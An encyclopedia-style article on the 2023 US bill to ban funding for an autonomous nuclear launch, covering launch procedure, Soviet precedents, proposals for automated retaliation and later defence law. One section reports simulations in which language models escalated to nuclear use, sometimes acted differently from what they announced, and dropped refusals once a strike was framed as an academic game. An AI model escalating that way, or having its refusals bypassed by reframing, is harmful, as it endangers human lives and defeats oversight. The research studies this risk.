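# The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023

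## How the United States decides on a nuclear launch, and its rules on machines before 2023

The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023 was a bill in the US Congress that would have barred the federal government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system outside "meaningful human control". It would have put into law a principle that until then existed only as executive policy.

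### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications a government uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide on a response and carry it out. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The work is divided into informing (finding out what is happening and telling the president), deciding (choosing whether and how to use nuclear weapons) and executing (getting the order to the weapons and firing them). Software plays a large part in informing, a smaller part in executing and, according to public accounts, almost no part in deciding.

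Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the sequence for a surprise missile attack, the case that shaped the whole system. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of large rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can detect the missiles in flight roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where they started. Another system combines the satellite and radar data, on the principle that a warning should rest on two independent sources that work by different physics, such as infrared and radar. The United States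 has used a network of computers to combine radar data since the 1950s, according to Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, an extract from the book *The New Fire*.

Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then assess the data and tell their commanders what they have detected and how confident they are that it is an attack. More senior people join an emergency conference in stages, ending with the president. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officer at the Pentagon would probably bring the president in immediately. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that officers can have very high confidence in a warning but that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

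The president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. He may ask for advice, but he does not need his generals or Congress to agree, and neither can overrule him, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces*. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", which holds a book of prepared strike options. The president can pick one, ask Strategic Command to draw up a new one if time allows, or wait. According to Knight-Boyle, the only technology in this step is the secure communications link.

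The president would have little time to decide. A missile from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the US coast takes perhaps half that. Detecting the attack, assessing it and carrying out a launch also take time, so some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to understand the information and decide. He could order a launch before radars have confirmed what the satellites reported. He cannot check the warning himself in that time, so an error in what he is told can determine the decision even though a human makes it.

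The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the executive branch's periodic statement of nuclear policy, puts less emphasis on time pressure. It says that in the most plausible scenarios there would be time for full deliberation, and that US forces can withstand a first strike and so need not launch under attack. A president who starts the process himself, with no attack under way, also faces no deadline. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called him in that situation, he would have asked why nuclear weapons had come up.

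To give the order, the president reads a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves his identity but does not unlock any weapon. The command center turns his order into an encrypted message, reportedly of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. Preparing the message could take a minute. Launch crews compare the authentication codes with those on a sealed card from a safe. For land-based missiles, each two-officer crew enters the plan number into a launch computer, which targets the missiles, and the officers turn their keys together at the set time. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles and any two can launch them, so the other three could not prevent a launch by refusing. Land-based missiles can leave two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen.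 Nobody can recall the missiles once they are launched.

People are present throughout the execution of a launch order, but their job is to confirm that the order is genuine. The president and the officers who assess the warning can judge whether a launch makes sense before the order is given.

### The 1983 false alarm and Perimeter

Fear of a machine in this chain draws heavily on two Soviet cases, and they concern different parts of it.

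On 26 September 1983, three weeks after the Soviet military shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported five missiles launched from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at Oko's command centre, judged the report false, and the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* credits that judgement with preventing a mistaken retaliation. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons: a real US attack would have been a barrage, he doubted the satellite technology, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. He was also unusually well placed to doubt the warning, since he spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software, which according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) the Soviet military had put into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Protocol called for him to report the warning up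 the chain, according to an interview with the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017), but he checked for a computer malfunction instead.

Oko automated only the detection of launches and the alarm. An officer had to pass the alarm on, and Soviet leaders would then have had to act on it. It is doubtful that they would have, because Soviet strategy was to absorb an attack and then retaliate, whereas the United States kept the option of launching on warning. The evidence therefore does not establish the popular claim that Petrov saved the world. The warning software did fail badly, however, and Petrov caught the failure using knowledge the software lacked.

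That kind of check may be harder to keep with newer systems. Petrov knew a good deal about how Oko reached its conclusions. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment is correct.

Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, concerned both the decision to launch and its execution. Soviet planners devised it in the 1970s so that their arsenal could still be used after a sudden strike on the leadership. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), an early public account, dated a test to 13 November 1984, when US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair wrote that the system allowed thousands of warheads to launch automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action.

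Later accounts differ on whether Perimeter could launch automatically. According to the *New Fire* extract, the system looked for signs of a nuclear strike and then tested its links to the General Staff. It stayed dormant if the links worked; otherwise, it bypassed the normal procedure for ordering an attack and left the decision to a junior officer in a bunker. *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that declassified interviews with former Soviet officials revived the possibility of full automation, with no officer making the decision, but also raised doubts about whether the system was reliable or even fully deployed. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* treats the question as still open. It also compares Perimeter's command rockets, which would have broadcast the launch order to missile forces below, with a similar American relay system.

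Both accounts say that people would have armed Perimeter. The National Interest's *Dead Hand*, quoting *Wired*, describes a system that lay semi-dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. The 1993 newspaper description that The War Zone quotes also begins with officials sending a coded message to activate it. The accounts disagree on whether the system, once activated, still needed a person to launch the rockets. This matters for any rule about human control, since a government could claim that a person who arms such a system has already made the decision. The 2023 bill leaves less room for that claim because its definition requires human control over the time, location and manner of use as well as over targets.

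### US policy by early 2023

The Pentagon's general rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The department replaced it with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) on 25 January 2023, three months before the bill. Under both versions, a weapons system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Both require weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force.

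That standard permits autonomous weapons, and a design can meet it without a person approving each engagement. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguity of the 2012 wording in the new text, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still describes "appropriate levels" as lacking a clear definition. An official quoted in a Department of Defense news article called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change".

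The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three to approve them again before they are fielded. Some systems are exempt, including operator-supervised defences that protect bases and vehicles against incoming fire. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

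The directive does little to address nuclear launch. It sets no separate rule for nuclear weapons, and the 2023 version excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which seems to leave out software that combines warning data or drafts options for a president. It also binds only the Department of Defense and not the CIA, a gap that Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic criticized in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. That gap matters less for nuclear launch than for armed drones, since the department operates the nuclear forces.

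The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent federal advisory body, addressed nuclear weapons in its 2021 final report, in the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. It recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, repeat this in the next Nuclear Posture Review, and press Russia and China for similar commitments. The commissioners regarded this as existing policy, because a launch already required the president's explicit authorisation. They argued that stating it publicly would reduce rivals' fear of a surprise strike by an AI-enabled system and might draw equivalent pledges.

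The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify such pledges. They favored seeking them anyway because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each side may build something dangerous if it expects the other to. A country that is confident its rivals are not automating their launch systems has less reason to automate its own. The commissioners admitted in a footnote that this argument would not persuade a government that trusts machines more than people to carry out launch orders. It might not have persuaded the Soviet planners behind Perimeter either, because they feared an American strike on their leadership, whether a person or a machine ordered it. Although the commissioners wanted humans to make the launch decision, they supported using AI in early warning and in combining data from several sensors, where, according to another footnote, it might eliminate false detections.

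In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Department of Defense stated that the United States would in all cases keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This covers more of the process than the commission's formula, since it presupposes that the president decides and requires a person in the steps before and after. The statement does not define which actions are "critical" or how much the person must do, so an officer who relays a computer's finding without the means to question it is arguably in the loop.

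All of this was executive policy. A deputy secretary of defense had signed the directive, and a successor could rewrite it. Each posture review states the policy of the administration that issues it; the 2022 review, for example, dropped "hedging against an uncertain future" from the stated roles of nuclear weapons. The commission could only advise. A later president seeking more automation in nuclear command and control could have withdrawn the human-in-the-loop commitment without asking Congress, and courts would have had no statute on the matter to apply.

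### What Congress can write into law

Congress usually legislates on such matters through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises defence spending. The House and Senate armed services committees each report a version, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) records for fiscal year 2027, and both chambers must then agree on one text. The effect of a clause depends on its type. A funding prohibition is binding and forbids officials to spend federal money on a stated purpose. It works much like a ban on the act, because almost everything the government does requires money. Congress can also attach a condition to funding, as in section 154 of the 2026 act, which limited certain Air Force funds until the service submitted a report on its plans for an airborne command post. A statement of policy declares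 US policy and stays in law when administrations change unless Congress repeals it, but it forbids no specific act and carries no penalty. Section 1638 of the 2025 act, on AI and nuclear safeguards, is a statement of policy. A sense of Congress records an opinion and binds nobody. The 2023 Senate bill combined a sense of Congress that artificial intelligence should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon with a funding prohibition, and only the prohibition would have had legal force.

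## The text of the April 2023 bill and the arguments over it

The version Markey introduced in the U.S. Senate is five pages long. More than half of it is findings, and only one sentence would have been legally binding.

### The clauses

The bill's nine findings explain why Congress is acting and impose no duties. They cite authorities for the view that people must control nuclear weapons, quoting the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the National Security Commission's recommendation and the State Department's February 2023 declaration on military AI. On the law of war, they cite a treaty rule against indiscriminate weapons, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual on commanders' duty to reduce harm to civilians, and a 2021 report in which Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic argued that robots lack the compassion and judgment to treat people humanely. Another finding lists the effects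 of a large nuclear war, from firestorms to failed harvests.

One of the bill's findings takes its definition of an autonomous weapons system from the superseded 2012 version of Directive 3000.09. This error is harmless because the definitions clause adopts the directive as it stands when the bill is enacted. The clause also means that the Pentagon could not later narrow the law by rewriting the directive.

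In the bill's sense of Congress provision, Congress would have declared that lethal autonomous nuclear weapons outside meaningful human control cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It would also have declared that artificial intelligence should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The bill then prohibits spending federal money in any fiscal year to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch, with an autonomous weapons system that is outside meaningful human control. The words "any fiscal year" would make the ban permanent. The prohibition does not mention artificial intelligence, so it would cover a simple rule-based machine as well as one that learns from data.

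The clause forbids spending money "to use" such a system, which seems to leave the Pentagon free to research, build and test one. The clause's heading uses the word "deploy" instead, and an official could argue that a system that is switched on but has not fired has not yet been used to launch anything.

The bill defines "meaningful human control" as human control over which targets a system selects and engages, and over the time, location and manner of its use, but it does not define "control".

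### Three kinds of system

The ban would clearly cover a machine that chose its own targets and fired nuclear weapons at them with no person involved. A system like the Soviet Perimeter is a harder case, because its designers could set the targets in advance and let the machine choose only when to launch. No human would then control the time of use, so the system would fail the test for meaningful human control. But that test applies only to an autonomous weapons system, and a government lawyer could argue that a machine firing at preset targets is not one because it does not select them. The text does not rule out this reading, although it would exempt the best-known example of what the sponsors feared, which is a strong reason to reject it.

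The words about selecting targets seem to be aimed at software that picks targets for a person to approve, yet they may have little effect. Under the directive's definition, an autonomous system must be able to select and engage targets without further human action, so the ban would not cover software that drafts a target list but cannot fire. If the software could fire the missiles, whether the ban applied would depend on whether approval amounts to control. An officer who examines each target and can strike it off the list surely has control, but it is doubtful that a president with a few minutes to accept or refuse a finished plan does.

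The bill would not have restricted decision support, meaning software that only warns of an attack or recommends a response, even if the warning of incoming missiles goes to the president. The posture review's policy of keeping a human in the loop covers actions critical to "informing" the president as well as executing his orders, so the bill is narrower here than the policy its sponsors said they were codifying. The bill is stricter in another respect, because it lists what the human must control and the posture review does not.

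The prohibition may also not cover a program that made the president's decision for him and sent a valid order to human launch crews, because the program is arguably not a weapons system and people would still carry out the launch. This arrangement plainly goes against the bill's sense of Congress, but that section is not binding.

The bill sets no penalty and requires no reports, certifications or inspections, so Congress would have had to rely on the Pentagon to disclose how much of the launch process it had automated. This weakness is more serious than in most spending limits, because the first sign of a violation might be a nuclear launch. However, the bill does not let the president waive the ban, even in wartime.

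### The sponsors' reasons

In a press release reprinted by Framingham Source, the sponsors presented the bill as protection against "any future change in policy" that would let AI make launch decisions. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that humans alone, "not robots", should command, control and launch nuclear weapons. He applied the same principle to all deadly force, especially the most dangerous weapons.

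Lieu, a California Democrat who studied computer science, argued that AI was developing extremely fast, that nobody could say what its role in society would be, and that members of Congress owed future generations "responsible foresight". *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary of his work by his office, applies the rule to AI "no matter how advanced", so his case does not depend on machines being unreliable. It adds that so grave a decision needs someone accountable for it. Lieu and Markey still held this position in September 2026, when they wrote to President Trump that AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself, as IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026) reported.

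Buck, a Colorado Republican, accepted that the military can use AI appropriately for national security, but he called using it to deploy nuclear weapons without a human chain of command "reckless" and dangerous. He told Fox News the aim was to make sure "there is a human in this process", which is a looser standard than his bill sets.

The press release quotes the other three sponsors but not Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, whose position is clearer from his later actions. In October 2024 he welcomed President Biden's memorandum directing agencies to make the most of advanced AI for national security, according to ARLnow's *Beyer Statement on President Biden's National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In July 2026 he, a Republican and another Democrat introduced a bill to require human oversight or a human decision-maker for any intentionally lethal strike by an autonomous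 weapon, according to Representative Barrett's office in *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (2026). Like Buck, he accepts military AI, but he would require human control over far more than nuclear weapons.

Markey and Lieu were also trying to restrict the president. On 14 April 2023, twelve days before the House received the AI bill, they announced that they were reintroducing their Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act. It would forbid a president to launch a nuclear first strike unless Congress had authorised it, according to Senator Markey's office's *Bill would prevent any American president from launching a nuclear first strike* (2023). A president who ordered an unprovoked strike through the normal procedure would violate the first-use bill but comply with the AI bill. An automatic retaliation after a nuclear attack would violate the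 AI bill but comply with the first-use bill. The AI bill does not change the president's sole authority to order a launch, and it does not specify that the human in control must be the president.

### Support and the end of the bill

Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, endorsed the bill on 3 May 2023. In a statement from the group, its director, the former congressman John Tierney, supported the bill as a way to reduce the risk of a launch by mistake. Pandolfo reported in *Oppenheimer biographer endorses Democrat bill to bar AI from launching nukes* that Kai Bird, a biographer of Robert Oppenheimer, supported the bill after meeting Markey.

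Lieu's House bill had 25 cosponsors, 20 Democrats and five Republicans, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The Republicans on the bill's record are Buck, Alexander Mooney, Juan Ciscomani, Zachary Nunn and Marcus Molinaro. Markey formally introduced the Senate version on 1 May. It had no Republican cosponsors, only the Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley and the independent Bernie Sanders.

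The House sent its version to the Armed Services Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee, and the Senate sent its own to Armed Services. Neither version moved further. By July 2023 Lieu was trying to add similar language to the annual defence bill, as Kasperowicz (2023) reported in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand 'human control' in defense policy bill*. The original bill expired with the 118th Congress in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now marks it as defunct in its entry *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

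No member appears to have reintroduced the 2023 bill under its old name in the next Congress. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, included a similar ban in a wider bill in March 2026. According to her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), that bill reserves the launch decision to the commander in chief, a point the 2023 text left open, and covers detonating a nuclear weapon as well as launching one.

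### Existing policy and automation bias

When the bill appeared, Thalen, in *Lawmakers introduce legislation to prevent AI from launching a nuke*, asked whether it was paranoia, a necessary safeguard or an exercise in futility. There was an obvious reason to call it futile, since US policy already kept a human in the loop, as the sponsors admitted. They answered that a statute would outlast a change of policy. That answer is sound, but it does not apply to warning systems, which the bill did not cover.

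A more serious difficulty is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's output and stop looking for evidence against it. The bill would have permitted a launch that a president ordered because software had wrongly reported an attack, since the president would still have controlled the targets, time, location and manner of use.

Removing the person from the decision would not fix a faulty warning, which would then lead straight to a launch. Stanislav Petrov caught the false alarm of 1983 partly because he knew the warning software, and a president would lack that knowledge. Requiring a human decision preserves the chance of catching an error but does not make catching it likely.

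Extending the ban to all decision support would also have had drawbacks. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, gives an example from 1962, when US intelligence had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts connected the photographs only in January 1963, after US leaders had planned to bomb and invade the island. O'Brien argues that software able to make such connections quickly would help keep a crisis stable. He thinks AI should assist the decision-maker but never replace it, a position close to the bill's.

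### The case for an automatic response

The sponsors were guarding against an idea that had already been proposed. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that the United States might need an automated response system because new weapons were reducing the time a president has to decide. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, and ballistic missiles cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who put the flight time of a hypersonic cruise missile at perhaps six minutes. They also feared that stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected an attack.

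In Lowther and McGiffin's scheme, the president would decide in advance which response fits which attack. AI would then detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described this as giving AI control over the launch button, which is fair even though a president would have approved the options. Lowther and McGiffin themselves wrote that their system would go beyond Perimeter because it would determine the response from its own assessment of the threat. The 2023 bill would almost certainly have barred the system, because AI would choose both the response and its timing, and the president's earlier approval of the options would not amount to control over either.

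Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They set out three alternatives: forces that could better survive a first strike, such as missiles moved by road and rail; a policy of striking first when intelligence indicated an imminent attack; and weapons placed close to rivals, to put those rivals under the same time pressure and push them toward arms control. They called AI "no panacea" and saw a particular problem in training it, because nuclear war can't be practised repeatedly the way a program practises the board game Go. They wrote that their main concern was that existing plans ignored the loss of time.

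O'Brien denied that much time had been lost. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long flight, which gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo could threaten coastal cities and ports but not Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. He conceded that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but said that danger has existed for decades.

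O'Brien also doubted that a machine could handle unreliable and incomplete evidence. An enemy has good reason to feed false data to American sensors before a crisis and to attack the sensors and communications once fighting starts. In Go, by contrast, both players can see every piece. He admitted that people might also fail under these conditions, but he saw no sign that a computer would do better. He preferred cheaper ways to gain time or guarantee retaliation: mobile command posts, backup communications, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government is gone.

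O'Brien is more convincing on long-range weapons than on cruise missiles launched nearby, because the vulnerability to those missiles is old but still exists. Even against them, speed matters only if waiting would leave the United States unable to retaliate. Submarines hidden at sea make that unlikely, and according to the 2022 posture review, US forces could withstand a first strike. The sealed letters would also work without automation. Like Lowther and McGiffin's plan, they rely on a decision made in advance, but a submarine commander would still have to judge whether the conditions in the letter had been met.

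*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible with an automated system behind it, because people then have less power to hold back. If so, a government could want such a system even when it has ample warning time. But the same loss of human control would leave nobody to stop a launch after a false alarm.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

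Several researchers have tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, handle nuclear decisions. Payne, of King's College London, had three models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action that could differ from it. The simulation occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate a technical failure or an unauthorised act, and only the side responsible knew that this was an accident.

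The share of games in which each model reached each level was as follows:

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

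These rates are high, but the design probably pushed them up. Every game produced a winner, the models played leaders with assigned personalities, and the scenarios included threats to a regime's survival. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other scenario details. The tournament also had no human players for comparison.

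A much larger test found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the framing and which country the decision-maker represented. They posed every prompt five times with the options in random order and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended using a nuclear weapon most often, at 1.9%, but it also recommended no escalation most often, at 58%.

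The models' inconsistency is more troubling than the average rates. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt included added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues note that advice may reasonably differ between countries, but that does not justify different answers to an identical prompt.

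Even the language of the prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a ten-round contest over a fictional resource. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and a launch would win the game with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds so that earlier choices could not affect the result. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. A refusal to discuss nuclear use is also a weak safeguard, because several models refused when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the question became a move in an academic game.

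None of these experiments tested a real command system or measured whether officials would follow a model's advice, so they cannot show how strong automation bias would be. In Payne's games, a model's choice took effect unless an accident changed it. This is close to the arrangement the bill would have barred, and the results give good reason to bar it for models like these. Jensen and colleagues instead asked models to recommend a course of action, which the bill would have allowed. An official who received a single answer from such a model would not know that asking the same question again might produce a different one.

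## How the idea entered annual defence law, 2023 to 2026

With the bill stuck in committee, its sponsors turned to the NDAA. On 13 July 2023, Markey said that Congress must keep AI "away from the nuclear button". His office had filed more than a dozen amendments to the fiscal year 2024 defence bill, Fox News (2023) reported. He based one on the Block Nuclear Launch bill. Others sought nuclear disarmament or would have moved money from nuclear weapons development to vaccine research. Being filed alongside these was unlikely to help the AI amendment win Republican votes.

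Neither the amendment Markey filed nor the similar language Lieu sought in the House appears to have become law. After President Biden signed the following year's Act, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode said that until then there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems". Encode published the quotation in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, which celebrates a provision the group had lobbied for.

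### Section 1638 of the fiscal year 2025 Act

That provision is section 1638, whose text is in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. It is titled a sense of Congress, but only its first half is one. In that half, Congress says "considered use" of AI could help the nuclear forces by making strategic communications and early warning networks more secure, and by making planning more efficient and so reducing the risk of collateral damage. AI could also improve models of how weapons function, which helps with stockpile stewardship, the work of keeping old warheads reliable without test explosions. Congress adds that even these uses need "particular care", so that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

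The other half is a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress lists three ways this could happen: through how weapons systems function, the validation of communications from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when people carry out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons.

The section does not define these terms, but each has a fairly clear place in the launch procedure. A fault in AI software that let a missile fire without an order would be a failure of functionality. Launch crews validate an order by comparing its codes with those in their safe, and a program that accepted a forged order would compromise that validation. A positive human action is something a person must do before a weapon can be used, such as turning a key. A machine that launched unless an officer stopped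 it would not meet this standard, because it could launch without the officer doing anything.

Supporters have described the section as stronger than it is. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* called it a policy that nuclear weapons must remain under "meaningful human control", and Encode wrote that it keeps final authorisation under human control. Neither phrase is in the text. Congress asked for human action in *carrying out* the president's decision and assumed that the president makes it. If a president let software choose the response and passed that choice to the launch crews, the crews would still turn their keys, and the positive human actions the section calls for would still occur.

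Lieu's office credits Lieu and Markey with the provision. Encode credits them too, along with Representative Sara Jacobs, and says it helped develop "key aspects" of the text. Encode worked with the offices of both armed services committees and led a coalition that included former defence officials, arms control experts and former National Security Council staff. Both Lieu's office and Encode have an interest in claiming credit, but their accounts agree about Markey and Lieu. The provision's wording shares so little with the two men's 2023 bill that other people probably did much of the drafting.

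### What changed between the bill and the law

| | 2023 bill | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct it addresses | Using an autonomous weapons system outside meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch | Using AI in a way that compromises nuclear safeguards |
| Technology | Any autonomous weapons system, with or without AI | AI only |
| Legal form | Ban on spending federal money | Policy on what "should not" happen |
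| Whom it binds | Every federal official who spends money | Nobody directly; it guides the whole government |
| What counts as a breach | Spending on a forbidden use | No defined breach; an official could only depart from the policy |
| Early warning and planning software | Allowed, mostly by omission | Encouraged, with care |

The automated response system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019 would have conflicted with both the bill and section 1638, because AI would have carried out the president's advance instructions with no further human action. Under the bill, an official who paid for the system's use would have broken the law. Members of Congress, by contrast, could have objected under section 1638 that the system contradicted US policy, and the Pentagon could have replied that it considered the safeguards intact.

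Section 1638 covers some dangers that the bill missed. For example, software that wrongly authenticated a launch order could start a nuclear war without being an autonomous weapons system, so the bill would probably not have applied to it. Congress chose a broader but unenforceable principle over the bill's narrow ban. That was a poor choice for anyone who feared a deliberate change of policy, but less so for anyone more worried about faulty software.

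Section 1066 of the same Act requires the secretary of defense to report to Congress every year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to a list of the Act's AI provisions by ETO, the research group that runs the AGORA database. The 2023 bill did not require such reports. The reports ought to cover a nuclear weapon under autonomous control, but they might not cover a program that advises a president or decides for him.

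### The fiscal year 2026 Act

The Center for AI Policy wanted the next Act to extend the policy on human control to every strategic decision about escalating a war. It argued that AI might be able to choose a suitable target but should never decide whether to start a war.

Congress seems to have had other priorities. The fiscal year 2026 Act was signed on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, and contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many aim to speed up its adoption, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, while others require the Pentagon to write standards. None of the five provisions that ARI praises in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* concerns a nuclear launch. ARI is an advocacy group that lobbied for several of the five.

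Two of the five could still affect nuclear command and control. Section 1533 creates a team to write a framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, with more scrutiny for riskier uses and an approval process. Nuclear command would presumably rank among the riskiest uses. Section 1535 sets up a committee of senior officials to study how advanced AI may develop and how the military should adopt it, with a report due to Congress by the beginning of 2027.

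### Executive policy since January 2025

The sponsors' main argument for a statute was that a later administration could abandon the policy of keeping a human in the loop. The second Trump administration does not appear to have publicly abandoned the policy, but it has withdrawn guidance that supported it.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security "and associated guidance". This presumably also rescinded a prohibition in the framework issued alongside Biden's memorandum, which had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human from the loop in actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, so it neither restates nor withdraws the commitment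 in the Biden administration's 2022 posture review, which may still stand because it has not been revoked.

Some of the memorandum's general language supports human control. AI systems must be controllable, which the text defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Commanders remain accountable for how their units use AI. The Pentagon must adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command, defined as a succession of *individuals* who hold authority. A program that ordered a launch by itself would fit badly with that definition. AI must also comply with applicable law, which includes section 1638. The sponsors' argument has now had a small test, since the statute stayed in place when a new president cancelled his predecessor's guidance with a signature.

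Analysts disagree about whether the memorandum makes AI governance more cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compares it with Biden's memorandum and describes a shift from careful governance to fast adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compares it with the free hand Trump gave technology firms when he returned to office, and sees the administration becoming more cautious. For nuclear launch, the relevant comparison is with Biden's rules, and the public safeguards are now weaker than they were under those rules.

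The memorandum also required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September 2026) and review it every year after that. The White House set the same deadline for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". If the annex contains a rule on AI and nuclear launch, the public cannot know whether it is stricter or looser than the old one.

Strategic Command has said it wants to use AI for decision support. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said at a conference in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but that the United States must never let it make the decisions. The command would therefore lose little from a ban on AI launch decisions, but a ban that also covered planning or warning software would affect it much more.

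### The proposals of June 2026

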